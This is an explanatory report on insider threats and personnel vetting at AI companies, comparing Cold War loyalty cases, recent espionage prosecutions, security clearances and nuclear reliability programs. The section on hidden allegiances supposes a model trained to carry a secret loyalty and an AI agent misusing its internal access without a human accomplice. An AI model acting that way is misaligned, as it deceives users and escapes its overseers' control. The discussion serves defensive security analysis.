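- designating groups as Communist on facts that gave no basis for it (*McGrath*, though several justices would have gone further);
- reopening a case that the employee had won, as the Loyalty Review Board did (*Peters*);
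- using the 1950 act to dismiss someone summarily without finding that the job affected national security (*Cole*);
- dismissing an employee in breach of the department's own regulations (*Service*);
- taking away a private engineer's clearance, and with it his profession, without letting him confront his accusers (*Greene*).

The Supreme Court never decided:

- whether Truman's loyalty program as a whole was constitutional;
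- whether the government may dismiss one of its own employees as disloyal on the word of informants she cannot identify, the question on which it tied in *Bailey*;
- whether a contractor's employee may lose a clearance in that way when the President has expressly allowed it, although in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Court left most clearance decisions to the executive branch;
- whether Congress could exclude every member of a hostile organization from a few truly critical facilities, as Brennan thought it might.

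## Which hidden allegiances worry AI companies, and what vetting is proposed?

An insider with a hidden allegiance at an AI company might serve a foreign state, a rival company, a leader or faction that wants a model secretly loyal to it, a cause, or even an AI system. Companies therefore have no single enemy to look for, and they have no equivalent of the Attorney General's List to consult.

An insider's actions would depend on whom he served. A state or a rival would mostly want to steal the model weights or the methods used to produce them. A faction would gain more by altering a model's training than by stealing its weights. Someone devoted to a cause might do either, or might try to stop the work.

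Few cases are publicly known, and news coverage has made them seem clearer than they are. In the two best-known cases, prosecutors have so far failed to prove that the engineer was working for a foreign government.

### The engineer with a company of his own

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential information to his personal cloud account. According to the Justice Department press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. The pages described methods rather than model weights, but they could help a competitor build the machines it needed to train its own models.

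Ding took on his other commitments while working at Google, so a background check at the time of hiring could not have found them. Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, and he told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make an AI supercomputer of his own. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

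On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. They also argued that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

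On August 20, less than seven months after Ding's convictions for espionage, a federal judge acquitted him on those counts and upheld the rest, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The talent-plan application was ambiguous, since an entrepreneur who only wanted a subsidy would have written much the same thing.

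Descriptions of Ding as convicted of stealing for China's benefit are therefore out of date. The judge let stand his conviction for theft, which he committed while starting a competing business, so a case that many people cite as foreign espionage now looks more like commercial disloyalty, although Google lost the same documents either way. Ding is appealing, and in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

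In a related case, a federal grand jury indicted three other engineers from San Jose for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and for obstructing justice. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, they allegedly transferred confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran. These are only allegations, and sending data to Iran would not prove that the engineers worked for its government.

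### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The company reported it to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9. OpenAI dismissed him. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and has not yet been tried.

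According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that office cameras filmed the employee near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also asked an internal software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Investigators say he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

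Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder and encrypt its memory card. That research would suggest he took some care, although leaving his wallet beside a recorder would be careless.

But the complaint gives no motive and identifies no recipient. OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he wanted to know what executives were saying to one another, which could have been about research methods, business plans or something else.

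The Saudi connection came up mainly in the argument over bail. Prosecutors told the court that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100," meaning he agreed. The exchange appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

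The Saudi government's conduct after Alfozan's arrest looked bad for him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. At the hearing on October 19, Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would cover even $10 million, said it "seems like a blank check" and kept Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors said that day that they might bring more charges, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026).

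Five weeks later, on November 24, Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that."

Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. The prosecutors replied that this "appears to presume, without support," that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They may still find such evidence, but for now the messages fit both a spy reporting to a patron and an engineer with a job offer from home. A consulate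 may also help an arrested citizen who never worked for it.

The recorder is stronger evidence than the messages because it concerns something he allegedly did. OpenAI says it identified him by using its AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. His nationality and friends seem to have become a factor only later. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access.

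### Applicants under false names

Anthropic warned of a different problem, job applicants with false identities, in the filing it made before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It wrote that impostors had already targeted it and that it expected more. This is stronger evidence than most warnings in such filings, where companies list possible dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, usually without showing that anything has happened. The warning does not identify whom the impostors were working for or indicate whether any of them got a job.

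An impostor could serve a state, a rival or only himself. If hired, he could do whatever the job allowed, from copying internal documents to changing code. Ordinary checks are better suited to this problem than to any other in this section, because an employer can usually verify whether an applicant is the person named on his diploma without asking about anyone's politics.

The other danger in the filing is that staff may come under outside pressure after they join, which identity checks do not prevent. Constantin lists the case of a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company, among several recent episodes that have made Silicon Valley take state espionage seriously. An employer who treated a frightened engineer as disloyal would give her a reason not to report such pressure.

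### Serving a leader, a cause or an AI system

The other allegiances are harder to illustrate because almost no cases are known. A faction could use its access to the training data or code to build in the "secret loyalty" that *AI Integrity* warned about. The model might seem to serve everyone but favor one executive, party or government whenever the stakes were high. No such model seems to be publicly known, though a successful one would be designed to avoid detection.

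The closest public case came in May 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. Grok had started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users noticed within hours. The change was much cruder than a loyalty acquired in training, which could be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, while written instructions are easy to inspect and reverse.

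Vetting is weak against a company's own leaders, who may be the people best placed to give a model a secret loyalty and who also decide whom to vet. They could tell others to do the work or change the rules, so they would not need to steal anything or evade the access controls. Screening junior engineers would not help much, except perhaps by ensuring that someone honest was in a position to notice.

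The federal government has a similar worry about its suppliers. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" could disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum relies on contract terms "or other means" rather than checks of the suppliers' staff. It also would not address a model secretly loyal to someone in the government.

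In the best-known recent case of allegiance to a cause, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, setting a gate alight, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction." He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. He seems to have had no connection with the company, so staff vetting could not have stopped him.

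An employee with the same convictions could do things an outsider can't, such as sabotage a training run or give research to people she trusted more than her employer. Someone with the opposite conviction, that powerful AI should belong to everybody, might publish the weights. The intern who allegedly tampered with a model's training caused the kind of damage such employees might intend, but there is no good evidence that the intern was acting for a cause. Opinions are also a poor guide to who is dangerous, because many people join AI companies to work on the risks that frightened the man in San Francisco.

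There has already been a mild case of an employee's allegiance to an AI system, though he was open about it. In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA, one of its language models, was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had found it a lawyer. Google dismissed him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules. Someone who shared his sympathies but hid them could try to copy a model's weights out of the company to "free" it, or could grant an AI agent permissions it should not have.

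An AI system could also act without a human accomplice. Companies now let AI agents read internal documents and write code, which gives the agents some of the access that makes human insiders a concern. Personnel vetting can't address this risk because an agent has no employment history to check, so companies have to depend on testing it, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does.

### RAND's five levels

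RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, whose lead author was Sella Nevo, sets out the most widely used scheme for protecting model weights. The scheme defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that level should be able to stop, rather than starting with allegiances.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
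| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders appear at Level 3, which can understate the threat they pose. An employee acting on her own might have little skill at covering her tracks and nowhere to send what she took. If an intelligence service gives her tools, money and instructions, she belongs with the attackers at the highest levels. As a company's technical defenses improve, a foreign state has more reason to recruit or coerce someone who already has access.

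RAND's main recommendations on access included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and setting up programs to detect insider threats. Limiting access also makes vetting easier. For example, if a company with 5,000 employees let only 50 of them access the weights, it could check those 50 carefully without putting the other 4,950 through the same questions.

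Level 5 is the scheme's most ambitious level, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Nevo has also proposed a plan for reaching it, and the SL5 Task Force has drawn up a standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to Just Security, the standard proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, which are stricter where access is more sensitive.

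### What the federal government has offered

The presidential memorandum on military suppliers also contains the federal government's offer to help with vetting. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI.

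Besides "assisting with personnel vetting," the partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, running joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, and improving data center security. Agencies may also give AI companies technical support like that available to defense contractors. The memorandum devotes at least as much space to "malicious distillation," in which an outsider trains a copycat model on a better model's answers, without needing an insider's help.

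The offer does not define personnel vetting, specify which employees agencies might check, set a standard for an adverse finding, or provide a procedure for answering one. Under its closing provisions, it creates no enforceable legal rights. Agencies did not have to announce which companies had accepted, so employees may not know whether the government has looked into them.

The memorandum lets companies turn down the government's help, but a company could accept it even if its employees object. An engineer who objected to a federal check might then have to choose between accepting it and giving up her work. This is still much less than Truman required, since the government has not ordered anyone to investigate AI staff.

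Khawam and Schnabel, who study how export law applies to AI models, suggest in Just Security that the government could keep any sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and give the company a recommendation about access. They think this would also reduce conflict with California's rules on background reports, which can require an employer to show applicants what an investigator found. The company would then act on evidence it had not seen, as William Greene's employer did in 1953.

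### How export controls locked out Anthropic's foreign staff

On June 12, 2026, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. It told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any destination, or to give a **foreign person** access to them inside the United States. In US export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee.

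The second part of the requirement relies on the "deemed export" rule in US export regulations. Under that rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in an American office counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have dealt with it for decades, usually for particular designs or documents. Applying it to an entire AI model meant that a French researcher in San Francisco could need a license to use the system she had helped build.

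Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign-person employees. After about two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access.

Nobody had accused these employees of anything. The government had not examined their contacts or conduct, and the restriction fell equally on people from allied and hostile countries. For eighteen days it affected their work more harshly than most vetting would have, though it was neither a vetting measure nor a judgment about their loyalty. The settlement covered only those two models, so the department could still impose the same restriction on another company's model at any time.

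Members of the administration had earlier floated the idea of deliberately barring foreign employees of US laboratories from all frontier models, according to a report in The Information summarized by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that June. Officials dropped it, but the letter to Anthropic revived the industry's fear of such a policy.

The number of people a bar would affect is hard to estimate because the companies don't publish the figures. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. This is a good measure of how much the industry owes to immigration, but it would overstate the effect of a bar because it includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and Americans who took a degree overseas.

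China is the most important source of both talent and worry. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The Chinese government runs programs to recruit such people. If American companies shut them out, some would presumably go to work for China, the country the policy was meant to hold back.

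### Scrutiny matched to access

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to use a more selective method, the technology control plan, which is a written set of procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department already publishes guidance on what a plan should contain, including physical and computer security, training, personnel screening and regular self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel would have each company screen foreign-person employees more closely the more harm their access could do.

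| What the employee can do | Proposed scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, as most employees do | A check of immigration status and of government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons knowledge or hacking ability | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Move raw model weights, or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and factors adapted from the guidelines for security clearances |

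In the rules on arms exports, "substantive contacts" include regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass technology on. Nationality alone does not prohibit access under those rules, but the wording is still broad. An engineer who phones her parents in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and a company would need some way to distinguish her from an engineer with a hidden allegiance.

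Khawam and Schnabel also want companies to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. In most industries it is enough to log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file, for example when an evaluator asks an unreleased model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Recording these exchanges would discourage misuse and help investigators reconstruct it. The logs would cover what people do with their access, whatever their loyalties.

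Even with individual assessment, current law would still require a deemed-export license for some work. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to receive technical data on the arms-export list. Under the proposal, companies might have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests, but would not keep them away from the models in general.

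These tiers fit the harm people fear most, the loss of the weights, better than they fit the two best-known cases. Ding took documents about chips and supercomputers, and depending on his duties he might have fallen into the lowest tier. Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder in a room he had no authority to enter, so the access his job gave him was not the main problem. Ordinary security measures, such as a limit on copying files to personal accounts or a camera in that room, would have had a better chance than the tiers of stopping either man.

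### What the companies do now

Much of what AI companies have disclosed about their defenses concerns buildings and computers. According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it separates visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

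AI companies have brought in some very senior people from the security services. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Such people know how foreign services recruit spies. They also come from organizations where answering intrusive questions is a normal condition of employment, which most software engineers have never experienced.

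OpenAI seems to have been slow to limit what its staff could see. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as AsiaOne reports. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and tangled that it may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

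Some of the employees who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI disputes this. It says it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and has no model weights in the shared repository. Former employees may have grievances and the company has a reputation to protect, but both sides agree that it has recently tightened security. One of the sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

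Much less is public about how the companies vet people. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it carries out strict personnel vetting, along with access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Strict vetting could range from confirming an engineer's degree to questioning her about relatives abroad.

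## How does a security clearance differ from vetting for safety?

The US government has two strict kinds of vetting, and an AI company could borrow from either. A **security clearance** is a government finding that a person may have access to classified information. **Reliability vetting** is how officials and employers decide who may safely work with nuclear weapons, power reactors or the deadliest germs, and it continues for as long as the work lasts. The two address different risks, such as a loyal technician who is too ill or angry to handle plutonium, or a calm and sober one who is working for a foreign intelligence service.

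### Getting a clearance and keeping it

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. With narrow exceptions, they must also be US citizens. These rules limit how useful clearances are to AI companies. Model weights belong to a private company and are not normally classified, so an agency ordinarily has no reason to clear an engineer just because she handles them.

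An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her relatives and contacts abroad, her debts, her drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check her answers against records and, for the highest clearances, interview her and people who know her. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

The government used to repeat these investigations every five or ten years, depending on the level of clearance, and in between it relied largely on people to report their own troubles. It is now moving to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an official to anything new. This should help, because most known insiders turned against their employers after joining (Martin and Mercer, 2025, *I'm Sorry Dave*). But a records search can't detect conduct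 that leaves no record, such as most secret meetings with foreign officials.

The agency that runs most background checks is also using AI to make small decisions and then bring them to a human. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports how much time the agency hopes to save. Applicants will welcome the speed, but small decisions can matter, such as which of two people with the same name a record belongs to.

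### Thirteen guidelines and any doubt

Since June 2017 federal agencies have judged clearances by the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime;
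- the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

Only the subjects in the first line are directly about loyalty. Most of the others concern whether a person is honest, careful and hard to blackmail.

Adjudicators have to weigh all the reliable information, good and bad, which SEAD 4 calls the "whole-person concept." They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again. Suppose two analysts each owe $40,000. One had a medical emergency and is repaying on schedule, while the other hid gambling losses from his family. SEAD 4 treats the first debt as largely excusable and the second as a warning. A single serious problem can still be enough for a denial.

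In some respects the guidelines are much fairer than the rules of the 1950s. Adjudicators may not hold sexual orientation against anyone, or draw a negative conclusion merely because a person has seen a counselor. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify an applicant. A relative abroad counts against an applicant only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation, so an engineer with parents in Shanghai would get an individual assessment, though probably a hard one.

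SEAD 4's guideline on allegiance is closer to Truman's item (f). It states that "there is no positive test for allegiance," only negative signs. One of these is "association or sympathy" with people or organizations that use or advocate force, or other illegal means, for purposes such as overthrowing the government. There is no list of organizations, and a person can answer that she didn't know the group's unlawful aims and left when she learned of them, or that she was briefly involved out of curiosity. Ruth Schmidt's bookshop would probably not have counted as such an organization. But the wording is broader than the test Nixon adopted for federal employment in 1974, because sympathy alone can count.

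SEAD 4 is also harsher than Truman's program in one way. In 1951 a loyalty board needed a "reasonable doubt" to recommend dismissal, while adjudicators today must resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security. The stricter standard is easier to defend for access than for employment, because a leaked secret can't be taken back and someone denied access may still have a good career. That defense is weaker when the job depends on the clearance, as William Greene's did.

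### Oppenheimer, loyal but not cleared

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. He had many Communist friends in the 1930s, and his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party. The Army knew this when it cleared him during the war. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, also knew it when it cleared him again in 1947.

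In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the following month. By then he was only an occasional consultant, and his contract was due to expire on June 30, 1954.

A three-member board heard testimony from about forty witnesses in April and May. The most damaging evidence concerned a lie Oppenheimer had told security officers to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier. During the war, Chevalier had told him of a man who could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused to have anything to do with it, but he waited months before reporting the approach, and then made up a story about it.

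The board concluded that Oppenheimer was "a loyal citizen" who had been discreet with secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his lack of candor and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, whose rapid development he had opposed. On June 29, one day before his contract ran out, the Commission upheld the result four to one. Its main opinion omitted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and cited defects in his character and his continuing association with Communists. One commissioner in the majority also called him disloyal.

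Loyalty and security risk are different, and lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of a foreign power would count heavily against anyone under SEAD 4. But Oppenheimer's lie was eleven years old, and officials had known about it when they cleared him in 1947. Since then, the main change was that he had made powerful enemies in arguments over nuclear policy.

The hearing was also unfair. Before it began, the board spent a week reading FBI files with the Commission's lawyer. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed information from his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman. Oppenheimer's chief lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when the board discussed classified information.

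The physicist Isidor Rabi, testifying for Oppenheimer, thought the proceeding unnecessary. "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period," he told the board. The Commission could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract lapse without passing judgment on him. Revoking his clearance could not erase what he already knew, and the same would be true of a senior AI researcher.

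In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision on his security clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission, whose work her department had inherited, had broken its own rules. John S. Service had won his case on similar grounds in 1957. Granholm did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have had the clearance.

### What judges will review

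Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. Nobody had accused him of disloyalty, but the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose earlier convictions and his past drinking, and he lost his job.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court considered what it called a "narrow question," whether the Board could review the reasons for denying his clearance, and held by five votes to three that it could not. The majority thought an outside body without expertise could not reasonably judge such a prediction about someone's behavior. The Board could still check whether the Navy had given a cause, whether it had actually denied the clearance, and whether it could feasibly have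 moved Egan to a job that didn't need one.

*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the Egan case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute, but that officials often cite it as proof of nearly unchecked presidential power. Most people who challenge a clearance denial still lose. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

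A harder question is whether a president can revoke clearances to punish people for their politics. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and Joe Biden, as ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) recounts. The order also covered Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers, and he sued that May.

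The government admitted skipping its usual procedure, but argued that the revocation was "a quintessential political question" that no judge could review, Law & Crime reports. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali disagreed and ordered agencies to restore Zaid's clearance while the case continued. He called the revocation "retribution" against a lawyer for his choice of clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025). He found that Zaid would probably prove that the government had violated his freedom of speech. Because the government barely disputed why it had singled Zaid out, Ali did not have to decide whether Zaid could keep a secret.

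The order covers only Zaid, not the fourteen other people the president named. The government obeyed it but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke his clearance again on their own, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal on May 14, 2026, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech group that supports Zaid, still listed the case as undecided in late June. Four large law firms are also defending rulings against executive orders aimed at them.

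An AI company that required clearances for work on its models would give federal officials considerable power over its staff. If an official used that power badly, an engineer who lost her job as a result could not count on a court to correct the decision.

### Working with nuclear weapons

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives, or who guard, transport or have access to large quantities of weapons-grade material. It aims to find people whose judgment or reliability "may be impaired" by illness, alcohol, drugs or anything else that could make them dangerous, according to the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004).

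A manager who wants to add another job to the program must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary. If such controls are feasible, the manager must use them instead. An AI company could usefully adopt the same rule.

Everyone in the program goes through the same review each year. A supervisor assesses the person's conduct, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them, and a security specialist reviews their file. Participants also take a written psychological test every third year and unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see one of the program's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties. People who handle nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

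Members of the program must report any behavior, their own or a colleague's, that could indicate a problem. The warning signs include money troubles, unusual stress, angry outbursts, repeated absence and sudden changes of mood. They also include "any unusual conduct" that tends to show unreliability, which is nearly as vague as "sympathetic association." A supervisor with a grudge could use that phrase against someone, though he would eventually have to defend his judgment.

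The best feature of the program is temporary removal. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off the dangerous work at once. The regulations describe this as a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and it is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. A technician whose marriage is collapsing could spend a few weeks on other work and then come back, so she has less reason to hide her trouble than if reporting it meant losing her income. Truman's order had no provision for this kind of temporary removal.

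A person who is permanently removed receives the reasons in writing, although the department may withhold parts of the report, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Witnesses testify under oath, and she can cross-examine them as far as national security permits, two protections that Dorothy Bailey didn't have. But the person has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking her back, and the judge must resolve any doubt against her. Evidence that she has recovered since the decision doesn't count.

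The program is important, but its future is uncertain. In *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), the Department of Energy set the program's rules to expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless it extends them, as part of a broad plan to cut regulation. It gave most of the other rules on its list only one year. The department said it would withdraw the plan if it received serious objections.

### Power plants and pathogens

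The company that runs a nuclear power plant decides whom to trust, under federal rules, which makes the plant a closer model for AI companies than a weapons laboratory. The rules, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, require "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are trustworthy and reliable. They also cover anyone who could affect safety through a computer, even remotely.

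The company checks each applicant's identity, jobs, credit, criminal record and reputation, and a licensed psychologist arranges a standard test. The applicant must first consent in writing, and she has a right to see the information and correct mistakes. After she starts work, her colleagues must report worrying behavior, and a supervisor reviews her every year. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for jobs such as network administrator. Every 31 days, it must also review its list of people allowed into the most vital areas.

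A person whom the company turns away can learn the reasons, respond and get an independent review by the company's own management. The company may withhold an informant's name, as the FBI could in Bailey's case. Other plants can see the refusal, and they may not let her in, even under escort, until she passes the full set of checks again. That precaution is reasonable, but it means that one company's mistake can restrict her access to plants across the industry.

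These requirements may soon become lighter. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed fewer random drug tests for most plant employees and changes to the rules on access. The Commission expects its whole package of changes to save the industry at least $557 million over thirty years. The proposal would keep limits on working hours, except in emergencies that require staff to stay on site. Fatigue leads even loyal staff to make mistakes, and SEAD 4 does not address it.

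Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, run a similar system. The federal government first checks each person for legal disqualifications, including serious criminal convictions and membership in a terrorist organization. The laboratory then makes its own assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes three people a laboratory should worry about: an infiltrator posing as a researcher, an employee whom outsiders coerce or manipulate, and an employee who becomes dangerous after a major life change. Only the infiltrator necessarily arrives with a hidden allegiance.

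Laboratories must let staff report both themselves and their colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance encourages laboratories to let a researcher "opt out" of dangerous work for a while, for instance during a long illness, without having to report this to the government. It also suggests protecting people who report a colleague and planning for false reports. The program recommends allowing appeals against adverse decisions, but the regulations don't require it. A researcher could therefore lose the work she trained for because of a rival's complaint, without anyone outside her laboratory hearing her side.

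### The two-person rule

Some of the most important protections don't depend on judging anyone's character. Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two authorized people present must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

Requiring two people for every action answers Tom Clark's argument about "even one disloyal person" better than a loyalty program does. Suppose one employee in a thousand would misuse access to a dangerous system. If any employee can act alone, a company that gives 50 employees access has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one who would misuse it. If every action needs two people, and the company pairs them at random, the chance that both members of a given pair would misuse their access is about one in a million.

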